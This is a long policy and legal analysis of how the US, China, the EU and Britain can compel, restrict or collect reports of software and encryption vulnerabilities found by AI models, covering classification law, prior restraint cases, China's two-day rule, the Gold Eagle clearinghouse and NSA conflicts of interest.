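Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) quotes Rozenshtein as saying this order, unlike some of the administration's earlier moves against Anthropic, had a "facially plausible" legal basis, probably the 2018 Act. Just Security noted that it was unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic. Such an order is hard to challenge because Congress exempted decisions under the Act from the usual procedures for contesting agency actions in court. A company can still argue that the order is unconstitutional.

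The order applied to models, not to the vulnerabilities they had found. But a government that can stop foreigners from using a model could probably also restrict private transfers of the most dangerous vulnerabilities the model finds.

### Classification and the "born secret" rule

Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, officials can classify information, however dangerous, only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. An official with classification authority must also find that disclosure could damage national security. The permitted subjects include scientific matters and weaknesses in infrastructure, so a government-owned attack on a cipher would qualify.

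A private firm's own discovery normally doesn't meet the ownership test for classification. If the firm shows the discovery to the NSA, the agency can classify its own analysis but doesn't gain control of the firm's copy. Under Defense Department rules, a firm can choose to ask the government to classify its independent research without giving up ownership, though that choice would be hard to reverse.

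The Espionage Act is a less predictable risk. It punishes giving information about national defense to people who aren't entitled to it, and some of its provisions don't require the information to be classified. Courts have generally asked whether the government closely held the information, which would be hard to show for an attack the government hadn't known about. The risk would rise if officials told the firm that the attack also worked on a military system, because the firm would then also hold a government secret.

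Only nuclear information is secret regardless of who produced it. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing the material for them is classified from the moment it is created, even if a private researcher worked it out alone. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* notes that other information stays unclassified until the government acts. Congress could pass a similar law for cryptography or AI, but Fischer and colleagues thought this highly improbable in 2021, partly because many legal experts would consider it unconstitutional.

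### What the First Amendment protects

US courts presume that an order forbidding publication in advance, called a prior restraint, violates the right to free speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices whose votes were needed for the result wrote that the government had to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". They also noted that Congress had not authorized such an order.

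The government did better in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, had pieced together from interviews and public sources how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge in Wisconsin stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing his article. The judge relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which allows such orders, and on the danger of helping another country build the bomb. No appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning, because a newspaper published similar information that September and the government dropped the case.

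The *Progressive* case is the best precedent for silencing a firm that has found a catastrophic attack, but it is weak. It is one trial judge's preliminary ruling, and it depended on a nuclear statute that has no equivalent for cryptography. It also fits a broken cipher poorly, because people need to be warned before they can protect themselves by switching to another one.

*Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) is closer in subject. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program as a graduate student, and the government told him he needed a license to publish it. A federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that computer source code can be protected speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it isn't binding precedent, and the government loosened the rules in 2000 before the court ruled again. In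 *Junger v. Daley*, also in 2000, another federal appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code.

The First Amendment protects working attack code less than a written argument. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but held that Congress could regulate what the program did. A firm that published a mathematical proof would therefore have a stronger claim to protection than one that published a program for stealing bank passwords.

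### Payment for a secret

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property, so the government may have to compensate a company for taking one. Monsanto had given regulators data on the safety of its pesticides, which the regulators could disclose and use to assess competitors' products. The company could claim compensation only for data it submitted while the law guaranteed confidentiality.

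The right to compensation wouldn't usually stop the government from taking the secret. The Court refused to block the pesticide law because Monsanto could sue for payment afterward. A firm that had intended to report the attack and help people fix it would also struggle to put a price on its loss, because it never meant to sell the secret. An exploit broker could point to a market worth millions of dollars.

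### Applying the law to the unpublished attack

The government could probably obtain the attack. The most direct route is the information-gathering section of the Defense Production Act, while it remains in force, and a subpoena would work if the firm were already under investigation. Rozenshtein reports that another lawyer, Charlie Bullock, thinks Anthropic would most likely respond to an order under the Act by complying under protest and immediately asking a court to block it. That makes sense in a dispute over the use of a model, which a court can later stop, but it is risky for a secret, because a court cannot undo the disclosure once the NSA's mathematicians have read the attack. The firm would want a ruling before it handed anything over.

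Stopping the firm from disclosing the weakness would be much harder. If the firm hasn't applied for a patent, the government would probably have to ask a judge for an order and prove an exceptional danger. It would be least likely to get the order if the firm wanted only to name the weak cipher so that people could stop using it, and most likely if the firm planned to release a working program.

Even a weak case can delay publication, however. The government kept *The Progressive* from publishing Morland's article for more than six months without ever winning a final judgment. That could be long enough to move the most important systems to a different cipher, but somebody else might find the attack and publish it in that time.

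The government's position is strongest if the firm wants to tell an ally privately about a vulnerability. Commerce could treat a confidential briefing for British officials as an export and require a license, because the briefing is not a publication. It can sometimes impose this requirement by writing to a single company. The firm could argue that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre would be coordinating a fix, which the exemption for vulnerability disclosure allows. But that exemption may not cover attacks on encryption, and Commerce could change it.

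As a result, the firm might be free to tell the whole world about a vulnerability, including enemies, but not to warn one friendly government in confidence. Threatening to publish would therefore give the firm some bargaining power, though publishing could harm the people it wanted to protect.

The administration also has an unpublished framework for advanced AI models. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Outsiders can't tell whether it also covers findings until officials publish it. VandeHei compared the NSA's private efforts to slow AI developers' work on encryption to "a secret regulatory regime". When a company complies with an informal request, no court gets to decide whether the government could have ordered the same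 thing.

### How a contract or a clearance changes the answers

Most of the firm's freedom in this example comes from funding its own research and promising the government nothing. If the NSA had hired the firm to look for the attack, the government could classify the result because it was produced for the government. Under standard defense contracts, the government gets unlimited rights to technical data it paid for in full, narrower rights if the company shared the cost, and very limited rights if the company paid for everything. Contracts can also forbid a company from releasing even unclassified information about the work without permission.

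A company with several customers therefore needs to record who paid for each search. If its staff used the same model and computers for a defense contract and for their own research, the company and the government could disagree about who owned a discovery. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) calls the Defense Department's strategies for acquiring rights in AI systems "conflicted", so a company can't assume that one contract will resemble the next.

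A security clearance binds the researcher as well as the company. People with access to classified information sign a lifelong promise to protect it, and those with access to the most sensitive intelligence also agree to submit relevant writing for review before publishing it. Courts enforce these promises strictly. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without review, even though the government hadn't claimed the book contained classified information.

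If the NSA already knew of the attack and had classified it, a cleared researcher who found it independently might have trouble proving that the idea didn't come from a briefing. The rules for cleared companies also advise a company that thinks its discovery should be classified to protect it as though it already were, and to ask the relevant agency to decide. Companies without a clearance have no such instructions.

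The government has no general power to review private cryptography papers, and Inman failed to get one. The NSA's reported proposal to require clearances for sensitive cryptography work would involve background checks, but it could also give the agency much of that power by contract if researchers accepted clearances as a condition of doing the work.

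## Laws in China, the European Union and Britain on reporting flaws to the state

China requires companies to report flaws in their own products to the government within two days. The European Union requires a report within 24 hours, but only once attackers are using the flaw. Britain has no general reporting duty for private companies, though its government can secretly order a company to change its service so that officials can access users' data. The United States has no general reporting duty either, so an American AI developer can face stricter rules abroad than at home.

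### China's two-day rule

In July 2021, three Chinese agencies issued rules on security vulnerabilities in network products, which took effect that September. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) describes what the rules require of each kind of company or person. A company that provides hardware or software must check a suspected flaw immediately, arrange a fix, and report the flaw within two days to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. If the flaw is in a component from another supplier, the company must also tell that supplier. A company that refuses to correct a breach of the rules can be fined up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000).

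The rules only encourage outside finders to report to the government, but they restrict what else a finder can do with a flaw:

- The finder can't publish it before the vendor has acted, unless the finder and vendor assess it together and leave publication to the authorities.
- The finder can't publish tools made for exploiting it.
- The finder can't give undisclosed details to anyone abroad except the vendor.
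- During major national events, the finder needs the police ministry's approval to publish at all.

Lawyers and researchers disagree about who has to meet the two-day deadline. Duan and Xie list it only as a duty of companies that provide products. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide by Chinese lawyers, extends it to companies that run networks. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the US think tank Atlantic Council, extends it to flaws in products that a company only uses. On that reading, a large company would have to report almost any flaw it found in software it ran.

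China amended the law behind these rules on October 28, 2025, according to the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025). The Chambers guide still describes the two-day duty as current.

### How reports reach Chinese intelligence

The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, hacks foreign targets. Cary and Del Rosso used regulations and membership lists to trace how companies' reports could reach it. The industry ministry must share reports with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national team that responds to cyberattacks. The outside organizations that CNCERT/CC allows to access its own database include the Beijing office of the State Security ministry's 13th Bureau and a military contractor connected to the hack of the US insurer Anthem.

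The State Security ministry also runs a separate database and requires its private partners, of which there were 151 in 2023, to supply flaws. Cary and Del Rosso calculated from the entry requirements that these companies must together submit at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. These figures are quotas, so the companies may deliver a different number.

Some evidence suggests that the government exploits the flaws it collects. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found signs that the Ministry of State Security delayed publishing serious flaws while its hackers used them. In 2022 Microsoft reported that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and called the new rules a likely cause, but it had less than a year of data. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from the US congressional commission USCC, concluded that the ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government.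 None of these sources traces a particular flaw from a company's mandatory report to an attack. But the ministry has access to the reports and a motive to exploit them, so a vendor would be unwise to assume that its report stays with people who only want to fix the flaw.

The rules also seem to have reduced how much the public learns about flaws. CNCERT/CC published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems in its database each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. One foreign company was reporting flaws in its own products to the industry ministry, but said it received no reports in return about flaws others had found in them.

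Security companies could use the reports in a central database to detect attacks before a patch exists. Cary and Del Rosso thought this would be a significant advantage over the American system, but they couldn't confirm that the companies can see all the reports.

InternetUA's *ШІ змінює правила кібербезпеки* (2026) summarizes the journalist Chang Che's argument that China is better at gathering flaws than at fixing them. A week after the disclosure of the critical PHP flaw that researchers had found with an OpenAI model, owners had patched over a quarter of exposed services in the United States and 4% in China. That is only one flaw, and other differences between the two countries could explain part of the gap.

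### The penalty on Alibaba Cloud

Log4j is free software that records what a program does, and developers have built it into thousands of programs. On November 24, 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a severe flaw in it to the Apache Software Foundation, the nonprofit that supports it. Someone else made the flaw public before Apache had released a general fix.

The industry ministry heard about the flaw on December 9 from another organization, 15 days after Alibaba Cloud found it, according to Global Times' *Alibaba Cloud suspended from security platform for failing to report software glitch*. The ministry then suspended its threat-information partnership with the company for six months. *Apache Log4j bug*, in the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post, noted that telling the vendor first is the industry's norm, and that the new law "encourages" companies to tell the government first.

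On Duan and Xie's reading, Alibaba Cloud may have had no duty to report the flaw because it hadn't made Log4j. The ministry never publicly explained the penalty. *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, says the board asked China about it and got no answer. The board worried that such penalties would deter researchers from reporting flaws to maintainers. It found no evidence that China had known of the flaw before it became public, according to CyberScoop's *DHS Cyber Safety Review Board found no evidence China knew of Log4j*.

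The suspension was milder than a fine or a closure, but after it any Chinese company could see that the ministry expected early reports of serious flaws, even in software made by others.

### Chinese AI developers and Western software

That expectation matters more now that Chinese AI models find thousands of flaws. Zhipu reported finding 2,436 with GLM-5.3, including 1,097 of medium to high severity and some that were about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). The security company 360 claimed in June that its own model had found 3,432 flaws and that the government had confirmed 105 of them, so the government must have seen at least those 105 (ChinaTechNews' *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”* (2026)). In 2017, 360's chief executive called flaws "important strategic resources" that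 "should stay in China".

China's rules encourage, but don't require, a Chinese developer that finds a flaw in Windows to tell Microsoft. Until the flaw is public, the developer can't tell CISA or CERT/CC, or warn other Western companies that use Windows. It also can't threaten to publish on a fixed date, as Google's Project Zero does, so it has little leverage over a slow vendor. If the flaw is in an open-source component that the developer builds into its own products, the developer itself probably has to report it to the government within two days. The Chinese government could then know about the flaw while a volunteer maintainer in Europe was still checking whether it was real.

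The ban on telling foreigners could also complicate joint research. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a report by researchers at universities in Finland and China, who credited Chinese AI models with helping to find 63 weaknesses in post-quantum security technology, 25 of which they rated critical. Read strictly, the rules would bar the Chinese researchers on such a team from showing their Finnish colleagues an undisclosed flaw in someone else's product.

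### The European Union's 24-hour rule

European companies used to share information about flaws mostly voluntarily (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026, *Get Ready*). Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of connected products sold in the EU, from baby monitors to computer programs, to report severe security incidents and any flaw in those products that attackers are actively exploiting.

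According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting the flaw, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, adds that organizations supporting open-source software must also report, to the extent that they take part in developing the product. ENISA's online platform sends the reports to national response teams.

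An AI developer that finds flaws in other people's products is mostly outside this rule, which requires manufacturers to report a flaw once attackers use it. The developer didn't make the products, and attackers aren't using a flaw that only its model has found. Anthropic could therefore know of thousands of unfixed flaws in open-source projects without having to report any of them to the EU. A developer would have to report exploited flaws in its own apps, including those in any open-source code it built into them.

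In 2023, while the law was still a draft, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that it would give many government agencies a running list of unpatched flaws. They feared that hackers would steal the list and that the agencies might use it for spying. Cary and Del Rosso similarly thought that a database like China's in the United States would be "a significant target for foreign intelligence services".

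The main reply is that the EU's reports cover only flaws that some attacker already knows, so a thief would gain less from them than from a developer's list of undisclosed ones. A national team can also delay passing a sensitive report to other countries' teams, on grounds the European Commission specified in December 2025. But a flaw known to one group of attackers can be unknown to another. In 2025, for example, iPhone exploits spread from spies to criminals. The danger will depend largely on how much technical detail manufacturers include in their reports before a patch is ready.

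### Britain's secret notices

Britain's home secretary can issue a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group, describes this as a secret order that makes a company change its service so that the government can use its surveillance powers. The company can't reveal that it has received a notice, even to the US Congress, according to FIPR's *Explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025).

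The best-known notice went to Apple in January 2025 and leaked to the *Washington Post* the next month. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an option that keeps the encryption keys for a user's iCloud data on the user's devices, so Apple can't read the data even when a court orders it to. Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain rather than build a way in. Computer Weekly reported that a later court filing, based on assumed facts, indicated that the order covered iCloud users worldwide and went beyond Advanced Data Protection.

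Apple challenged the order in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025 (11KBW's *Julian Milford KC and Raphael Hogarth act for Apple* (2025)). In August US officials said Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But the Home Office issued a second order later that year, and the tribunal dismissed Apple's first case. By August 2026 Apple had filed another complaint. The second order covers users in Britain, according to court documents described in Channel Insider's *Apple Challenges New UK Demand for Access to Encrypted iCloud Data* (2026).

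A notice applies to the company's own service, so it would be a poor way to get an AI developer's list of flaws in other people's software. However, a company might have to create a weakness in its own product and keep it secret. If an AI model then found that weakness, the model's developer could probably report it, since the developer hadn't received the notice, but the company couldn't explain why no fix was coming. If the developer published the weakness at its usual deadline, it would unknowingly expose a surveillance method.

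GCHQ published an equities process in 2018 for flaws that British officials find themselves. The default is to tell the vendor unless there is a strong intelligence reason to keep the flaw secret.

### One flaw in four jurisdictions

Suppose an AI developer does business in China, the EU, Britain and the United States, and its model finds a serious flaw. The table shows what the developer must do if the flaw is in its own app, and what it must do if the flaw is only in someone else's product. The table uses Duan and Xie's narrower reading of the Chinese rules.

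| Time since the developer learned of the flaw | Its own app, no attacks | Its own app, under attack | Someone else's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | No report due | Early warning to the EU | No report due |
| Day 2 | Report to China's industry ministry | Report to China's industry ministry | No clear duty, though China encourages a report |
| Day 3 | No report due | Full notification to the EU | No report due |
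| Day 30, if a fix came out on day 10 | No further report due | Final EU report already due, on day 24 | No report due |
| Day 30, if there is no fix | No further report due | Final EU report not yet due | China forbids the developer to publish alone |

British and US law add no duties to this table unless the developer has received an order or signed a contract that imposes one. The developer would normally tell the other product's vendor on day 1, but only because its own policy requires it.

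The hardest conflict comes on day 30, when a company following Anthropic's new policy would aim to publish a serious flaw even without a fix. The Chinese rules forbid this, so a developer subject to both would have to give up its deadline or risk a penalty in China.

The developer's Chinese staff would have a problem sooner, because if they found a flaw in another company's product, they could tell that company but perhaps not their own headquarters in California, which is an overseas organization. Sending attack code from California to the Chinese ministry might need a US export license, because the exemption for vulnerability disclosure may not cover the ministry.

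A developer can avoid most of these problems by neither searching for flaws nor selling products in China. But many of the vendors it reports to sell there, and they must pass reports about their own products to the ministry within two days, often well before a patch is ready. The developer could leave exploit code out of its reports to those vendors, as Microsoft does with some of its security partners, but the vendors would then take longer to confirm a flaw.

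## Voluntary sharing with Washington and the pull of defense contracts

The United States asks companies to report flaws in their products to the government, whereas China requires it. During 2026 the White House set up several formally voluntary ways for AI developers to share their models and findings with the government. Some of the agencies involved also exploit software flaws for spying and buy the developers' products.

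| Date in 2026 | Arrangement | What companies provide | Who leads for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Early testing of AI models | Access to unreleased models | The NSA's director decides which models qualify |
| July 14 | Gold Eagle | Reports of software flaws | The Treasury Department |
| September 29 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | A promise to police themselves | The president |
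| October 4 | Super Intelligence Force | Cooperation on AI's security risks | The director of national intelligence |

### Early access to new models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with officials. This part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing.

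Under the new arrangement, the 30 days come before partners' access rather than public release, so the government could get a model like Mythos Preview a month before partners such as those in Project Glasswing. Officials could spend the month measuring the model's skill, or they could use it to search any software that interested them for vulnerabilities and keep what they found. A developer could forbid such searches, because the order allows for limits on how the government uses the model. Outsiders can't tell whether any developer has done so, because the administration hasn't published its framework for these models.

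Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let NIST, a civilian agency, test their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), companies that join the new program may get closer help from defense and civilian agencies but may face more probing questions about how they build, train and test their models. A developer can avoid those questions by not joining, which would leave a gap in what the government knows.

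Declining may be harder than the order suggests. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order that led Anthropic to disable two of its models. The administration relaxed the export-control order weeks later. By mid-July Anthropic had committed to giving officials advance access to its threat intelligence, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Nobody has shown that the export-control order led to this commitment. But a company that has just had to disable two models has a strong reason to agree to the next request, and the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress examine how the episode affects companies' compliance.

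### How a report moves through Gold Eagle

The June order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to collect vulnerability reports from many sources, rank them and coordinate fixes. The administration launched it on July 14 as Gold Eagle. The Treasury manages it, with contributions from CISA and the Pentagon, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. The Treasury's role makes some sense because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos Preview.

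Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, and The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describe the main steps:

1. A company or agency submits a flaw that AI has found. Officials also plan to look for flaws themselves, using closed models such as Mythos.
2. Gold Eagle's software helps check whether the flaw is real and removes duplicates.
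3. If the report meets CISA's standards for coordinated disclosure, it opens a case in VINCE, an online platform run by Carnegie Mellon University, the home of CERT/CC.
4. CERT/CC can then contact the vendor or maintainer.
5. Engineers from industry and government rank the flaws and work on fixes, and Gold Eagle passes the results to software makers, federal agencies and companies that run critical infrastructure.

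Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix anything. It also doesn't replace existing disclosure programs, so a finder can still report directly to the vendor.

The administration has published very little about the results. The White House's launch announcement, *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), said Gold Eagle had begun taking in and ranking flaws, but it gave no numbers and didn't name the participating companies. An official told reporters that administrators were still building a way to share details of flaws without leaking them. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was still unclear how much the program would achieve. By comparison, Anthropic's dashboard has faults but does include a total for patches.

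### Why experts doubted it

Most of the doubts were about scale. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for handling vulnerabilities, told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC doesn't have enough analysts for a program of this size. Reports could wait weeks or months for review. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

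One of Gold Eagle's jobs is to stop people from duplicating each other's code scans. It can do this only for participants, and Moussouris expects researchers elsewhere to keep scanning whatever they like. Dan Lorenc, who heads the software security company Chainguard, doubts that anyone will see the clearinghouse as the first place to report a flaw. He also thinks the need to check AI findings is "probably a bit outdated", because organizations have become better at sorting real flaws from false alarms. But in October, Anthropic still described human checking as its bottleneck.

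Several private groups are trying to do similar work, including the Linux Foundation with Akrites, Chainguard with Athena, and IBM and Red Hat with Lightwell. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding security company Corridor, saw no need for another government program. He pointed out that Congress had given this job to CISA before the Trump administration cut the agency back, and he wanted the government to rebuild CISA instead.

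In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris argues that no clearinghouse can set one order for installing patches that is right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. A flaw in payment software may be an emergency for the bank but irrelevant to the hospital.

Moussouris's most serious objection is that a central store of unfixed flaws would be a "bug jackpot" for thieves. Mozilla, Microsoft and F5 each lost information about flaws in their own products, but a thief who got into the clearinghouse could learn about flaws in many companies' products at once. CISA's recent record isn't reassuring. Moussouris notes that keys to the agency's Amazon cloud accounts sat in a public code repository for six months.

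Companies may also have legal reasons to hold back. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by submitting flaws. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers some protection against both, but *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, advised companies to check whether the law fully covers what they do through Gold Eagle. The law was also due to expire on September 30, 2026, and in July a senior official warned that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" unless Congress renewed it.

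Even the doubters thought Gold Eagle could help once a patch exists. Many hospitals and utilities don't know which flaws affect them, and some run industrial equipment they can't easily update. The government knows which industries foreign spies and criminal gangs are targeting, so it can tell those operators what to patch first or how to protect a machine they can't patch. Lorenc called this "a really important role for the government".

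### What the NSA could do with a reported flaw

The NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones. If a developer reports a flaw to the agency for defensive purposes, the NSA could use it for spying until the flaw is fixed, and would have a reason to want the fix delayed.

The NSA's formal role in Gold Eagle is limited. The Treasury had to consult the agency's director when setting up the clearinghouse, and the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, helps manage it. The NSA has a much larger role in testing models, since its director decides which ones qualify. It also does defensive work. The day after Gold Eagle launched, it joined CISA and agencies in Britain, the Netherlands and Japan in publishing advice on vulnerability disclosure, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*.

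In 2016 two former White House officials, Schwartz and Knake, questioned whether the NSA could be neutral in deciding which flaws to disclose, because its two missions conflict. The Intercept's *Ex White House Officials Criticize Vague Rules Around Disclosure of Hacking Tools* (2016) reports that they also wanted to stop the government from signing nondisclosure agreements when it buys exploits.

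The June order doesn't ban using submitted flaws to attack or spy on anyone. The closest restriction is in the 2015 information-sharing law. The U.S. Code lets federal agencies use threat information that companies share under that law "solely for" listed purposes and forbids any other use. Those purposes include protecting computer systems, identifying threats and vulnerabilities, and preventing a specific threat of death or serious injury. The law defines threat information to include security vulnerabilities, so using a submitted flaw to break into a foreign ministry's network looks illegal on an ordinary reading.

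An agency that wanted to use the flaw could still argue that the law allows it. The U.S. Code (2020) defines a "cybersecurity purpose" as protecting an information system or the information in it, so the NSA could say it was breaking into a foreign hacker's computer to protect American ones. It could also say it was breaking into a terrorist's phone to prevent a specific attack. Both arguments stretch the law, but the operations would be secret, so a court might never hear a challenge.

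The law also applies only to information that companies share under it. If the NSA already knew of the same flaw, or finds it with a model it is testing, the restriction doesn't apply, and the government would decide through its vulnerabilities equities process whether to disclose the flaw or keep it secret. An outsider who caught the NSA using a flaw that was also in Gold Eagle couldn't easily show where the agency had learned of it.

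Although the Treasury lacks experience, one advantage of giving it the lead is that a department responsible for banks has little to gain from leaving a flaw open. OODA Loop's *Vulnerabilities the Search for Buried Treasure and the US Government* suggests that the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security departments might favor telling vendors about flaws, while the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are more likely to want to keep them secret.

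### An intelligence chief as coordinator

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as the administration's response to a series of AI safety failures. The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

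A moral promise can still help the government get companies to cooperate. In December, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, invoked the accord when he called for cooperation over the encryption findings. No law required companies to consult him, but one that had publicly promised to act responsibly would have found it hard to refuse.

Clayton, who oversees the spy agencies, also leads the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, as the *Washington Examiner* reported. (The administration uses "super intelligence" as its official term for AI.) The task force will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure operators and civil society groups. CISA, the main civilian agency for cyber defense, had no announced part in it, as Geller (2026) points out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*.

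This has already affected who hears about flaws. The task force was one of several government bodies that learned of the critical PHP flaw through the process OpenAI described. There is no sign that anyone misused the warning, and officials would have had good reason to want the flaw fixed because PHP runs so many American websites. The temptation to misuse a warning would be greater if the flaw were in a product that few Americans use.

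### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Defense contracts give the government another kind of influence, because it can take its business elsewhere. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded Anthropic's model without the company's limits on military use, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to get it, though the Act would have been a doubtful basis for doing so. According to *IC Technology & Surveillance* (2026), an anonymous digest of intelligence news dated April 9, the Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defense work. The dispute led to litigation.

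It didn't stop the two sides from working together on software flaws. According to the same digest, Anthropic briefed the NSA, CISA and several parts of the Pentagon on Mythos Preview before announcing the model on April 7. An official later said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems, the Associated Press reported. In July the White House named Mythos among the models that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse would use, even though the Pentagon helps run it.

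The dispute was about how the military could use a model, not about who should be told of a flaw, but the government could apply the same kinds of pressure to a company that refused to share a finding or to delay a report. That pressure was limited because officials who needed Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems couldn't easily do without it. A developer with a clear lead can therefore refuse more government demands than a developer whose model has close substitutes.

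Demand from the military and intelligence agencies is likely to grow. On June 5 Trump signed a memorandum telling agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The Congressional Research Service reports that it also directs the Pentagon, the NSA and others to help companies secure their data centers and AI technology. This help would be welcome, because private firms have difficulty keeping out foreign spy agencies, but an agency interested in a developer's list of flaws would then be helping to guard it.

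### One router and five interests

Suppose a developer finds a serious flaw in a router used by an adversary's army, allied governments and hundreds of American hospitals. The developer paid for the search with its own money, and it sells AI services to the Pentagon and to customers abroad.

| Who | What they want | What they would ask of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The router's maker | Time to write a good fix | Tell us first, with proof that the flaw is real |
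| The defense customer | A way into the adversary's network, and safe routers at home | Tell us first, and wait before telling the maker |
| Foreign customers | The same warning that American agencies get | Tell us when you tell Washington |
| Hospitals | A patch, or some protection until there is one | Report it quickly |
| Employees with security clearances | To keep secrets without misleading colleagues | Let someone else decide |

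The defense customer has mixed interests, because soldiers at American bases may depend on the same router. A delay would let the NSA use the flaw for longer, but the hospitals would bear much of the risk without knowing about it. If rediscovery rates were ten times those measured in 2017, the chance of somebody else finding a given flaw within six months would be between 25% and 67%, though not everyone who found it would attack a hospital.

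The developer could refuse to delay reporting the flaw to the router's maker. The law gives the government little power to stop it, but the developer might then worry about its next contract. Foreign customers would have less influence, since their contracts might be smaller and export rules could make it risky to brief an allied government privately about a way to attack the router. If those customers later learned that Washington had known about the flaw for months, they might buy from someone else.

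The Pentagon might not have to ask a developer to delay reporting a flaw. A developer with thousands of unreported flaws has to report some before others, and a manager who knows that an important customer wants one kept quiet could leave it near the bottom of the list. The companies' policies set no deadline for that first report, so to an outsider the delay would look like an ordinary backlog. The Pentagon could also influence where the developer looks for flaws by paying it to search equipment that adversaries use, and the government could then classify the results.

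There is no public evidence that any AI developer has delayed a vulnerability report to please a defense customer. Anthropic's long backlog has simpler explanations, but the company's published data couldn't rule out a few deliberate delays among thousands of innocent ones.

Employees with clearances have a more personal problem. Suppose one learned in a classified briefing that the NSA was already using the router flaw, and a colleague without a clearance then found it independently. The employee couldn't tell the colleague about the operation. Arguing to delay reporting the flaw without giving the real reason would mislead the company, while staying silent would let the report go ahead and probably end the operation.

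A developer can reduce this problem by leaving disclosure decisions to people who have no clearance and don't work on defense contracts. Google's Project Zero, with its separate reports, is a partial model. But if developers accepted the clearances that the NSA has proposed for sensitive cryptography work, everyone who understood a new attack on encryption well enough to judge its danger would have obligations to the government.

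### Why cooperation may still protect more people

The router's maker can write a patch, but it may not know which hospitals own the router, particularly if they bought it through a reseller. CISA could warn hospitals directly and tell them how to limit the danger in the meantime. When attackers exploited the flaw in Log4j in 2021, CISA and private companies spent months finding and fixing the affected software. The June order also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools that few of them could afford alone, including the strongest AI models where appropriate.

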